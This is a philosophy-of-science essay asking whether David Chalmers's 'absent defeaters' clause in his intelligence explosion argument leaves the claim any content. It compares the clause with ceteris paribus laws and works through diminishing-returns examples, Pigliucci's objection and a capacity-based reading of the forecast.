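# The "absent defeaters" clause in intelligence explosion arguments and whether it leaves the claim any content

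## Chalmers's argument and the words "absent defeaters"

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level, which happens because each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind.

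In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt this reasoning as an argument with numbered premises, concluding that there will be superintelligence within centuries, absent defeaters. The phrase "absent defeaters" restricts the claim to futures in which nothing of a certain sort gets in the way. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about general laws with such hedges, the best known being "other things being equal", and some suspect that the hedge can leave a law either false or empty. The same suspicion arises about Chalmers's claim, because much can get in the way of a technology over several centuries, and a claim with an exception for every possible failure would give no information about the future.

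### The argument and its time frames

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, lies so far above the most intelligent human that the gap is at least as wide as the one between that person and a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine can reach any of these levels whether or not it is conscious. Lightly reworded, the argument runs:

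1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls the premises the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise. He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise, one from the prospect of emulating a human brain in detail and one from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He bases the extension premise on the expectation that people will create AI by a method they can easily improve. He supports the amplification premise with Good's reasoning, which he restates as a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

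The premises of Chalmers's emulation argument are that the human brain is a machine, that people will before long have the capacity to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. These show at most that people will be able to make AI. To predict that they will actually make it, Chalmers adds that, absent defeaters, systems use the capacities they have, a claim he treats as true by definition.

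Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long", in the conclusion, is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he rounds to "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so. He chose these wide margins deliberately. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

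The time frame also rules out some futures. *The Singularity: A Reply*, which Chalmers published in 2012, answers 26 commentaries on his article, including one by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson found the conclusion too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually raise intelligence without limit anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time frame. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and the resulting 90 points in 300 years would be enough for AI+ at best. The hedged claim therefore rules out a future in which nothing interferes and superintelligence arrives only after ten thousand years of slow improvement.

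### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that "prevents intelligent systems (human or artificial) from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent ...". His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that superintelligence would be bad and stop the research that leads to it. He concedes that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot rule out such events, although other considerations might show how likely they are.

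Chalmers thinks his definition of a defeater covers much less than everything that would prevent a singularity (his usual word for an intelligence explosion), and that his conclusion is strong enough to be interesting. Under the broader definition, he says, the conclusion would be "near-trivial", since it would amount to a forecast that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

Situational defeaters, one of the two classes of defeater, are unfavourable circumstances such as disasters and resource shortages. Chalmers's examples of disasters include global warfare, a runaway nanotechnological accident, and catastrophes caused by artificial systems themselves. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of a resource such as energy, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

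A motivational defeater is a missing or contrary motive. Humans may lose the wish to build AI as the event draws closer, or governments may block it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems may decline to create successors, either because they were designed that way or because they see that successors are not in their interest, and they may be able to stop others from trying. Chalmers thinks this is the more likely of the two classes, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power would then probably succeed first.

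A defeater of either class can arise before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++, so every line of the argument includes the words "absent defeaters". Chalmers first gives a shorter version that has neither these words nor a time frame, and it concludes simply that there will be AI++.

### Obstacles that are not defeaters

The clause also does not cover every way superintelligence could fail to arrive. On Chalmers's analysis, a singularity needs a capacity that amplifies itself, a correlation between that capacity and others that people care about, and systems that use these capacities. Defeaters interfere only with the third. Problems with the first two, which he calls structural obstacles and correlation obstacles, are reasons to deny a premise.

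A structural obstacle is a reason why the capacity for repeated improvement might not exist. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

Diminishing returns can prevent superintelligence even when no defeater is present. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers uses that figure to illustrate the threshold of superintelligence. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, as in his example of diminishing returns, the total gain never passes about 21 percent. This can happen even if the people and machines are at peace, have ample resources and want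 to continue. In that case there is no defeater and superintelligence still does not arrive, so the amplification premise is false, and so is the hedged claim.

A correlation obstacle arises if a self-amplifying ability does not bring other important abilities up with it. For example, programming ability might amplify itself from one generation to the next while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stays roughly the same. Chalmers regards the strength of such correlations as an open question, but suspects that enough capacities would rise together to make any explosion interesting.

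Chalmers's 2012 replies to critics show which objections the "absent defeaters" clause can answer. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may destroy itself through disease, environmental damage or weapons before it reaches a singularity. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was content with the limited conclusion that absent defeaters there will be one, a claim that survives even if Prinz is right. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. The clause does not answer this objection, which would defeat even the hedged claim if correct, because it concerns the capacity for improvement itself. Chalmers instead pointed to his stipulation that each generation exceeds its maker by at least a fixed amount, and granted that an opponent could still question whether there will always be a next generation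 of that sort.

### What a hedged claim rules out

A claim's empirical content is the range of possible states of affairs it rules out. "It will rain here tomorrow" rules out a dry day. "It will rain here before noon tomorrow" has more content, since it also rules out a dry morning followed by a wet afternoon. "Either it will rain here tomorrow or it will not" is certain to be true but rules out nothing, so it has no content. A hedge reduces a claim's content because some cases that would have counted against the claim no longer do.

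How far it moves depends on the kind of hedge. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange (2002) imagines Jones claiming that he can run a four-minute mile, *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). When Jones tries and fails, he explains that he meant except on a muddy track, or with a hurt leg, "or something like that". This hedge is open-ended because it excludes every interfering factor, and the mud and the leg are only examples. Without the final phrase, the hedge would be closed, because it would name every factor it excludes. Jones would then have to run the mile in four minutes on a dry track with two good legs, or admit that he was wrong.

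An open-ended hedge does not have to excuse everything. In Lange's example, Jones fails again, this time in good health and on a good track, and blames the date of the race, the third Sunday in March. Nothing about that date resembles mud or injury, and Lange concludes that Jones no longer attaches any definite meaning to his hedge. On this view, an open-ended hedge gets its content from a background understanding of what makes a new factor relevantly like the familiar ones. People who share that understanding can reject a bad excuse without having a list of acceptable ones.

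Some hedges look open-ended but can be stated exactly. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless somebody is hammering on one end, a rigid casing holds it in, and so on. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, observe that one condition from physics, the absence of external stress on the bar's boundaries, covers the whole list. They attribute a vague hedge of this sort to laziness, since a precise condition was available. A single general description can therefore close a hedge as well as a list can, if it is exact enough to settle new cases. But no such description seems available for "birds can fly", and any finite list of exceptions will leave out some flightless bird.

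"Ceteris paribus" is also ambiguous in a way that matters for reading Chalmers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) adopts the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's distinction between a comparative sense, in which other factors stay constant, and an exclusive sense, in which interfering factors are absent. In the comparative sense, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is, ceteris paribus, more likely to have an accident than a driver who is alike in other respects. Planets move in ellipses, ceteris paribus, in the exclusive sense, on the condition that no significant force except the sun's acts on them. A strong extra force would spoil the ellipse even if it never varied.

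"Absent defeaters" is an exclusive clause, like the one in the planets example, because it requires defeaters to be absent, and holding them constant is not enough. If every government banned AI research and enforced the ban equally strictly for three hundred years, the ban would stay constant but would still be a defeater. This classification is an inference from Chalmers's definition, since he does not present the phrase as a ceteris paribus clause.

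It is less clear whether the clause is open-ended or closed. Chalmers writes that potential defeaters "include" disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so these are examples, like the mud and the leg in the Jones case. In the 2012 reply he describes the exceptions as "certain specific defeating conditions", which sounds like a closed list, but a few pages later he again defines defeaters as anything that fits a general description. That description might close the clause, as the physical term closes the hedge about the metal bar. Whether it does depends on how well it classifies cases nobody has thought of yet.

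If five hundred years passed without superintelligence, a plain forecast of superintelligence within centuries would have failed. The hedged claim would not have failed on that evidence alone, because it matters why superintelligence never arrived. A war or a lasting ban may have prevented it, or a long run of improvements may have dwindled to nothing while everyone kept trying. Which possible futures would make the hedged claim false?

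## The law of demand and why a hedge can leave a claim false or empty

According to the law of demand, the price of a product rises when demand for it rises and supply stays constant. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, use this law to show what can go wrong with a hedged claim. Without a hedge, the law is false, because the price can fail to rise even when demand rises and supply stays constant. Sellers may not know that demand has risen, large numbers of people may behave irrationally, or an earthquake may stop the market from working normally.

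An economist can try to repair the law by adding exceptions for natural disasters, outbreaks of irrationality and so on. Earman and Roberts see little hope of finishing the list, because indefinitely many things could interfere. The economist can instead exclude them all with the words "so long as nothing interferes", but the law may then mean only that the "price will increase unless it doesn't".

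Lange described the problem as a general dilemma in 1993. He wrote that a claim people accept as a law often either "states a relation that does not obtain, and so is false", or is shorthand for a claim that "states no relation at all, and so is empty". An open-ended hedge protects the claim from counterexamples, but it can also leave the claim empty.

In symbols, the claim can take three forms. Let A stand for "demand rises while supply stays constant" and B for "the price rises". The arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

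1. A → B. If demand rises while supply stays constant, the price rises.
2. (A ∧ ¬D₁ ∧ ¬D₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Dₙ) → B. If demand rises while supply stays constant, and none of the n listed interferences occurs, the price rises.
3. (A ∧ ¬P) → B, where P stands for "something prevents B". If demand rises while supply stays constant, the price rises unless something prevents it.

A single market in which A is true and B is false refutes the first form. It refutes the second form only if whatever made B false is not on the list.

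Whether anything could refute the third form depends on how an economist decides whether P is true. If she takes the price's failure to rise as proof that something prevented it, then ¬P is true only where B is true. The third form then reduces to (A ∧ B) → B, which means that if demand rises and the price rises, the price rises, and no market could be a counterexample. If she instead accepts P only when she can identify a cause by other means, such as a price cap that the government has published, the third form keeps some content. It rules out a market in which demand rises, the price does not, and no such cause is present. So the third form is empty only if we also assume that every failure is a case of prevention. Defenders of a generalization can easily slip into that assumption, because a determined person can find some cause for almost anything.

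### Hempel's provisos

Lange credited the dilemma to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who wrote about "provisos" in 1988. Earman and Roberts think this misreads Hempel. Hempel's example is using Newton's theory to predict how the planets move. The prediction assumes that no forces act on these bodies except their mutual gravitation. Nothing in Newton's theory guarantees this assumption, which Hempel calls a proviso.

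Earman and Roberts point to two differences between Hempel's proviso and the hedge on the law of demand. The proviso belongs to one application of Newton's theory, and the laws themselves need no exception for magnetism or friction. The hedge belongs to the law of demand itself, which is false without it. Hempel can also write his proviso out in full, as a condition on the total force on each body, and nobody has managed that for the law of demand. Hempel was interested in the proviso's vocabulary. It has to use "force", a term of the theory, so the theory alone yields no predictions in terms that people understood before they had the theory.

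If Earman and Roberts are right, the dilemma does not apply to the laws of fundamental physics, because those laws need no hedges. It does apply to economics, because markets also depend on events that economists have no terms for. The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposed that context supplies the content of an economist's hedge, for example that the prices of other goods and people's tastes for them stay the same. Earman and Roberts find it wholly implausible that any condition in purely economic terms would turn such a generalization into a law without exceptions.

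### The thread and the magnet

The trouble with lists also appears in simple physical cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from a 1961 paper by the philosophers Canfield and Lehrer. A thread breaks if it carries a weight greater than its tensile strength, the greatest load it can bear. But if a magnet neutralizes the effect of the weight, the thread does not break.

Let T stand for "this is a thread", W for "it carries a weight that exceeds its tensile strength", and B now for "it breaks". The claim starts as (T ∧ W) → B. An exception for the magnet, M, turns it into (T ∧ W ∧ ¬M) → B. If somebody then supports the weight from below with a hand, the claim needs another exception. Each new version is true of the cases people have thought of so far but false of some case nobody has thought of. To stop the series, one has to add that nothing else counteracts the weight,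 which is itself an open-ended hedge. Canfield and Lehrer argued that any attempt to define such hedges away leads to an infinite regress of further ones. Strevens (2012) reports in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that some writers find it plausible that an exact statement of a hedged regularity would have to be infinitely long.

The claim about the thread can be stated without a list of exceptions. The magnet and the hand both reduce the tension in the thread, and the thread breaks if its tension exceeds its tensile strength. But this comes close to the definition of tensile strength, so it avoids the exceptions partly by claiming less. The example shows that adding exceptions one at a time can go on indefinitely. It leaves open whether a single well-chosen description could complete the hedge without emptying the claim.

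### Responses to the dilemma

Lange found both horns unacceptable. Anyone who accepts the first must say that scientists are wrong to call hedged generalizations laws, even though scientists use them to explain events and to work out what would have happened in other conditions. Anyone who accepts the second endorses claims without knowing what they mean. Lange's solution was to appeal to shared background understanding, the same kind that lets listeners reject a runner's bad excuse.

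Earman and Roberts doubt that this is enough of a safeguard. An astrologer can claim that, ceteris paribus, the time of a person's birth determines their personality, and add that only qualified astrologers know when the link holds. A scientific community could also quietly change what it counts as interference whenever new data came in. Its members would still agree with one another, but they would no longer be testing the law honestly. Earman and Roberts think that scientists can rule this out only if they can specify a law's content before they test it, without a vague escape clause.

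According to the encyclopedia, Schiffer, Woodward, Earman, Roberts and Smith are among the philosophers who conclude that there are no genuine hedged laws. Most of these philosophers accept that scientists use hedged sentences, but hold that such sentences have no clear meaning and cannot be tested, and so are not laws.

Earman and Roberts do allow for one kind of imperfect law, which they call a near-law. It has to be at least approximately true in most of the cases to which scientists intend to apply it, and nobody should be able to produce exceptions systematically. The laws of thermodynamics meet this standard. Physicists can make "most cases" precise because statistical mechanics gives them a measure of how rare the exceptions are, but they do not normally attach "ceteris paribus" to these laws. Psychologists and economists do use the phrase, and Earman and Roberts see no way to make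 "most cases" fully definite in those fields. They conclude that "ceteris paribus" is a sign of work in progress, where somebody has noticed a rough pattern and suspects that a precise one is nearby. On this view, the law of demand needs better economics. In the meantime, social scientists can test definite statistical claims, for example that two quantities rise together in a given population once researchers control for certain named variables.

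Other philosophers defend hedged laws. Nancy Cartwright agrees that the unhedged versions are false, and thinks the hedged ones may be true but "cover only those few cases where the conditions are right". Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey ask for an independent explanation of each failure. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, argues against Earman and Roberts that physicists have methods for dealing with disturbing factors, and so can test a hedged law that does not list them. Keil, however, in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, sees no real progress in postulating a further condition that would make such laws exact until somebody specifies that condition independently or gives a finite list of the law's possible defeaters.

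### Superintelligence in the three forms

These writers do not discuss Chalmers, so the application of the three forms to his claim is an inference. Let S stand for "there will be superintelligence within centuries". Nothing corresponds to A, because the forecast starts from the world as it is. The forms become:

1. S. There will be superintelligence within centuries.
2. (¬D₁ ∧ ¬D₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Dₙ) → S. If none of the n listed interferences occurs, there will be superintelligence within centuries.
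3. ¬P → S, where P now stands for "something prevents S". There will be superintelligence within centuries unless something prevents it.

The first form rules out every future in which the centuries pass without superintelligence. This gives it a lot of content, but Chalmers's argument does not support it, since he grants that considerations about AI cannot exclude a nuclear war. The second form is weaker, and if its list consists of war and government bans, it rules out futures with no war, no ban and no superintelligence. An asteroid impact that ended industrial civilization would refute it, but few people would think this showed anything about machine intelligence, and someone would add asteroids to the list, as with the magnet. If every failure to reach superintelligence counts as a case of prevention, the third form reduces to S → S and rules out nothing.

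Chalmers's wording doesn't exactly match any of these. Let D be the condition he stipulated, that something prevents intelligent systems from using their capacities to create intelligent systems. His claim is then ¬D → S, and it has content if D and S are both false in some possible future.

Diminishing returns provide such a future. Every system may be using all the capacity it has, so D is false, and superintelligence never arrives, so S is false too. P is true, because the diminishing returns prevent superintelligence. D and P are therefore different conditions, and the hedged claim escapes the second horn as long as people distinguish them.

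### Pigliucci's objection

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci did not distinguish between them. He heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York (CUNY) in 2009, before the article appeared, and attacked it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). He took "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way of any of the above". According to Pigliucci, when somebody asked what defeaters were, Chalmers more or less answered that they were anything humans or nature could throw at the development of artificial intelligence. Pigliucci wrote that if this is so, and if nobody classifies and analyses the defeaters, Chalmers has shown only that "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

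Pigliucci does not mention the debate over hedged laws, but his remark is essentially the second horn of Lange's dilemma, and it seems to be the closest anyone has come to applying that debate to Chalmers's clause. The word "proves" is a slip. A war could prevent superintelligence without proving anything in advance, and a proof that intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level would refute a premise of the argument without interfering with anyone's work. "Unless something prevents X" would have suited Pigliucci's point better.

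Chalmers agrees that a clause of that kind would make the conclusion near-trivial, and he expressly rejects it in the 2010 article. He and Pigliucci therefore disagree about which clause Chalmers was using. The article also includes the definition and classification that Pigliucci found missing. Chalmers thanks audiences at several places, including CUNY, for discussion, but he does not say whether this passage is a reply to Pigliucci.

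It is harder to judge whether the gloss was fair to the talk, because Pigliucci reports the answer from memory and the words he reports are ambiguous. A war or a ban is clearly something that humans could throw at AI research. Diminishing returns are a fact about how hard it is to improve intelligence, and a listener might or might not count that as something "nature" throws. In The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again*, Richard Brown, who attended the same event, accuses Pigliucci of a very poor grasp of the argument, but he is objecting to Pigliucci's view that Chalmers was extrapolating from the growth of computing power. On defeaters, Brown told a reader that he understood Chalmers to mean "unless something catastrophic happens, or unless we actively try to stop it". Brown had by then attended a seminar on the written paper, so his understanding may come from the paper as much as from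 the talk.

Pigliucci's gloss is unfair to the published claim, but it could become accurate depending on how people use the clause. If Chalmers's supporters responded to every stall in progress by insisting that someone must have lacked motivation or resources, D would be true whenever S was false, and the claim would have no more content than the third form.

### One event and many instances

The first horn is weaker against Chalmers's claim than against the law of demand, because the law covers every market and his claim concerns one event. Economists know the unhedged law is false because they already have counterexamples. Nobody has a counterexample to S, and nobody will have one for centuries. The hedge on the law of demand protects it from exceptions that have occurred, while "absent defeaters" guards against events that may never happen. Without that clause, Chalmers's forecast would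 be overconfident, but it could still turn out true. Keil cites the philosopher Peter Geach, who held that anyone who asserts an exceptionless regularity makes a "rash judgment that such interference never has taken place and never will". Asserting S involves the same kind of judgment, but only about one planet over a few hundred years.

A hedge can empty a claim about a single event as completely as it can empty a law. "The price of bread in Paris will rise tomorrow unless it doesn't" is as empty as the same claim about all prices everywhere.

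Chalmers's claim is harder to test than the law of demand. Economists can look for markets with no disaster, price cap or panic and see whether prices rise there when demand does. If prices often fail to rise in such markets, that is evidence against even the hedged law. Chalmers's claim is about the next few centuries, which will happen only once. If a war stops all AI research early on, ¬D → S is true whatever the machines could have achieved, and nobody finds out whether there would have been an intelligence explosion. The claim also cannot be a near-law in Earman and Roberts's sense, because a near-law is true in most of its intended cases and this claim has only one case.

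Chalmers's argument can still be partly tested, because it has several steps. If machines designed their own successors over many generations, and the gains shrank steadily while nothing interfered, that would count against the amplification premise long before the centuries he allows had passed.

Keil thinks such hedges belong in statements about particular cases, not in universal laws. On the most reasonable translation of the Latin, he argues, a ceteris paribus clause is indexical, so what it refers to depends on the occasion of use, as with "here" and "now". If he is right, "other things being equal" fits a forecast of one event better than it fits the law of demand. This helps Chalmers little, because "absent defeaters" does not refer to conditions on a particular occasion. It excludes anything of a certain kind that might happen over several centuries, so its content depends on how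 Chalmers defines that kind.

The forecast also rests on a general claim, Chalmers's principle that, absent defeaters, systems use their capacities. This principle applies to every system and capacity, so it resembles the law of demand much more closely than the forecast does. But a principle that is true by definition rules out nothing on its own, so the content of the hedged claim has to come from the other premises, about which capacities people and machines will have.

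## Defeaters defined as whatever stops a capacity from being used

The principle that systems use their capacities, absent defeaters, follows from how Chalmers understands a capacity. In a footnote, he assumes that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and "reasonably favourable circumstances". So if a system has a capacity and does not use it, it must have lacked either enough motivation or favourable circumstances. These two possibilities correspond to his motivational and situational defeaters.

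This is a demanding sense of "capacity". Someone who buys a lottery ticket may win, but she does not have the capacity to win, because most people who want to win and buy a ticket in good circumstances still lose. A trained cook has the capacity to make an omelette, since she will make one if she wants to and has eggs and a working stove. Similarly, saying that a machine has the capacity to build a more intelligent machine means that it would build one if it wanted to and conditions were reasonably good. The step from having a capacity to using it is trivial for Chalmers only because the claim that the capacity exists is already so strong.

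### The induction behind the third premise

Chalmers supports the third premise, the step from AI+ to AI++, by mathematical induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next.

He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ, and one system counts as "significantly more intelligent" than another if the gap is at least δ. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument then takes these steps:

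| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. | True by definition |
| (ii)(a) | If AIₙ exists, AIₙ₋₁ created it and is less intelligent than it. | True by definition |
| (ii)(b) | If AIₙ exists, then, absent defeaters, it uses its capacities to create intelligent systems. | True by definition |
| (ii)(c) | If AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it has the capacity to create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. | Substantive |
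| (iii) | If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++. | Arithmetic, on a suitable scale of intelligence |

Suppose AI₁ exists. AI₀ built it, so AI₀ can build something as intelligent as AI₁. By (c), AI₁ can build something at least δ more intelligent than itself. By (b), absent defeaters, AI₁ does so, and the result is AI₂. The same reasoning applied to AI₂ gives AI₃, and so on.

The words "absent defeaters" enter only at (b). Without (b), the argument would show only that each machine could build a better one, not that it will. Since (b) is true by definition, the argument depends mainly on (c), the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls its most crucial assumption.

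He also gives a version that does not rely on a general notion of intelligence. Let G be some measurable ability, such as programming ability, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that system x can give a system it creates. G amplifies itself if people can create systems with more G than they have, and if, among the systems that descend from these, a higher G always brings a G′ that is higher by at least the same ratio. In this version, a defeater makes the systems that x actually builds fall short of G′(x), whereas a structural obstacle, such as diminishing returns, keeps G′(x) itself low.

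Chalmers's case for the extension premise has the same pattern. He defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve. Two of his three steps follow from that definition, and the substantive step is that people will produce AI by such a method.

The induction alone does not establish "soon after", so Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

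### A world where nobody interferes and superintelligence never comes

The earlier example of two worlds, one with steady 10 percent gains and one with gains that halve each time, shows what the proportionality thesis rules out. Let δ be 1.1, so that each machine must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than its maker. In the steady world, the nth machine is 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as AI₀. This exceeds 100 when n is greater than log 100 / log 1.1, or about 48.3, which gives the figure of 49 generations.

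| Generation | Steady 10 percent gains | Gains that halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.214 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.214 |

The second column of figures has a ceiling because the gains add up to only 20 percent (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …). Compounding raises the total a little, but it can't exceed e^0.2 (about 1.221) and settles at about 1.214.

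Every machine in the second world builds the best successor it can, so (a) and (b) are true throughout. The thesis fails at its first application, because AI₁ is 10 percent more intelligent than AI₀, but the best machine it can build, at 1.155, is only 5 percent better than the best AI₀ can build. This failure makes the hedged claim false in the second world.

McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that a series like this reaches a limit, and Chalmers pointed to the minimum gap δ. In the halving world, δ only determines which step of the argument fails. With δ, the second machine is too small an improvement to count as an AI₂, so step (ii) is false. If any improvement counted, step (ii) would be true and there would be an AIₙ for every n, but none would be superintelligent, so step (iii) would be false.

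Diminishing returns do not always produce a ceiling. Suppose the first gain is 10 percent, the second is half of that, the third is a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on. The total grows without limit, but it takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach 100. At one generation a second, that is nearly two trillion years. The hedged claim is false in this world as well, because its deadline is "within centuries".

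Chalmers says that it would be enough for the thesis to hold for one value of δ, for some suitable class of systems, and for a limited number of generations, say 100. A world in which the gains stay at 10 percent for 60 generations and then drop to zero is therefore compatible with his claim.

The result also depends on the scale. Chalmers grants that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. If we replace each score in the steady world with 1 plus its base-10 logarithm, the starting score is still 1, but the score after 49 generations is only about 3. The gain per generation shrinks from 4.1 percent to 1.4 percent, although the machines are the same. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgements well enough for AI++ to mean intelligence far beyond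 the human level. This restriction makes the claim somewhat vague, but the hedge does not cause that vagueness.

### Why the gains might hold up

Chalmers gives several reasons to expect roughly proportionate gains. He thinks a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, so the next gain might be well above 10 percent. Even among humans, he says, small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance.

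Designers might also get stuck at a point where no small change makes a system more intelligent. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, because a design can vary in an enormous number of ways, and because a designer can sometimes see a promising but quite different kind of system and switch directly to it.

The Turing example is weaker than it looks because it compares designers by how important their products are, while the thesis is about how intelligent the products are. Turing's computer was far less intelligent than Turing. The example also covers only one step, while the argument requires the relation to hold over dozens of steps, most of them between machines that nobody has built.

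Chalmers is cautious about the thesis. In his 2012 reply, he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it and on what kinds of intelligence are possible, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on these questions. Later writers have tried to measure the returns to AI research, and critics such as Thorstad have disputed the assumption of sustained growth.

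Chalmers also argues that even if gains in intelligence dwindle, very fast machines could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In the reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and suggests that speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++. This does not make the hedged claim true in the world of halving gains, because Chalmers assumes in the 2010 argument that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. If his supporters counted very fast machines as superintelligent, the claim would lose content even if the hedge stayed the same.

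### Hedged laws as statements about capacities

Chalmers's argument combines unhedged claims about what people and machines can do with hedged claims about what they will do. Some philosophers of science treat hedged laws in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who denied in 1836 that laws have exceptions. The air keeps a balloon from falling, so it is false that all heavy bodies fall. Mill thought the real law is that all heavy bodies tend to fall, which is true even of the balloon, because its weight pulls it down while the air holds it up.

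Scientists often study a factor with every disturbance removed, then use the result to explain what happens in messier conditions. Nancy Cartwright argues that this makes sense only if the factor has a fixed capacity that it "carries with it from situation to situation".

Lipton's *All Else Being Equal* (1999) explains how this could give a hedged law its content. Unlike ordinary properties, dispositions such as fragility can be present without being displayed. On his view, "glass breaks when dropped, ceteris paribus" means that glass is fragile and does not easily stop being so. That is true even of a glass nobody ever drops, so we can understand the law without knowing when other things are equal. Similarly, a physicist who states the force of gravity between two bodies makes a specific claim, even if she does not know what other forces will affect their motion.

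We can restate Chalmers's claim in this form, although he does not do so himself. It then says that people will before long have the capacity to create AI, and that each system in the line that follows would have the capacity to create a better one, until the line reaches superintelligence. This capacity claim rules out more futures than the conditional "if there are no defeaters, there will be superintelligence":

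| Future | Conditional | Capacity claim |
|---|---|---|
| No war, and gains stay at 10 percent | True | True |
| No war, and gains halve each time | False | False |
| An early war ends AI research, and gains would have stayed at 10 percent | True | True |
| An early war ends AI research, and gains would have halved each time | True | False |

The two claims differ in the last row. War makes the conditional true even if the machines would have stalled anyway, in which case the capacity claim is false. Chalmers's arguments are about what people and machines would be able to do, so they support the capacity claim, though his conclusion, as worded, can be read as the weaker conditional.

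The comparison with physics is limited because a balloon has weight the whole time it is in the air, but AI₁ has no capacities until somebody builds it. If a war prevents that, the capacity claim is about a machine that never existed.

A balloon's weight also affects what happens when something counteracts it, and physicists can calculate by how much. Hüttemann gives the example of a carbon monoxide molecule, which both rotates and vibrates. Physicists describe how it would behave if it only rotated and if it only vibrated, then use a law of composition to work out how it behaves when it does both. Neither behaviour occurs on its own, but each contributes a definite amount to the result.

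We have no law of composition for AI research, that is, no law for how a capacity combines with whatever interferes with it. So we cannot tell from the capacity claim how much a badly enforced ban would slow the machines, or how long a shortage of money would delay them. Earman and Roberts raise a similar objection to tendencies in general. They ask how we can explain what actually happens by citing a tendency that may or may not be the dominant one. Hüttemann's answer depends on laws of composition, and he grants that these probably do not exist outside fundamental physics, although scientists may have local rules of thumb that serve the purpose.

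Hüttemann does offer a way to choose between rival hedged claims. Newton's first law says that a body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed unless forces act on it. Somebody could instead claim that every body rotates unless forces act on it. No apparent counterexample refutes either claim, because some force is always present. But as physicists reduce the forces on a body, its motion comes closer to what Newton's law describes, not to rotation.

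A rival to Chalmers could claim that, absent defeaters, machine intelligence will level off just above the human level. An early war would be compatible with both claims. To choose between them, we would need to see how gains in intelligence change as money becomes easier to get and restrictions ease. If the gains shrank just as quickly in the best conditions anyone could arrange, that would support the rival.

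### Hume's revenge

Lipton raises an objection to his own view and calls it Hume's revenge, after the philosophers who follow David Hume in thinking that laws only describe patterns of events. They ask what a word like "fragile" means. It can't just mean that a thing would break if dropped, because a fragile vase may survive a fall onto a thick carpet. It has to mean that the thing would break if dropped, ceteris paribus. The hedge has moved from the law into the meaning of the word, and what it excludes still has to be explained.

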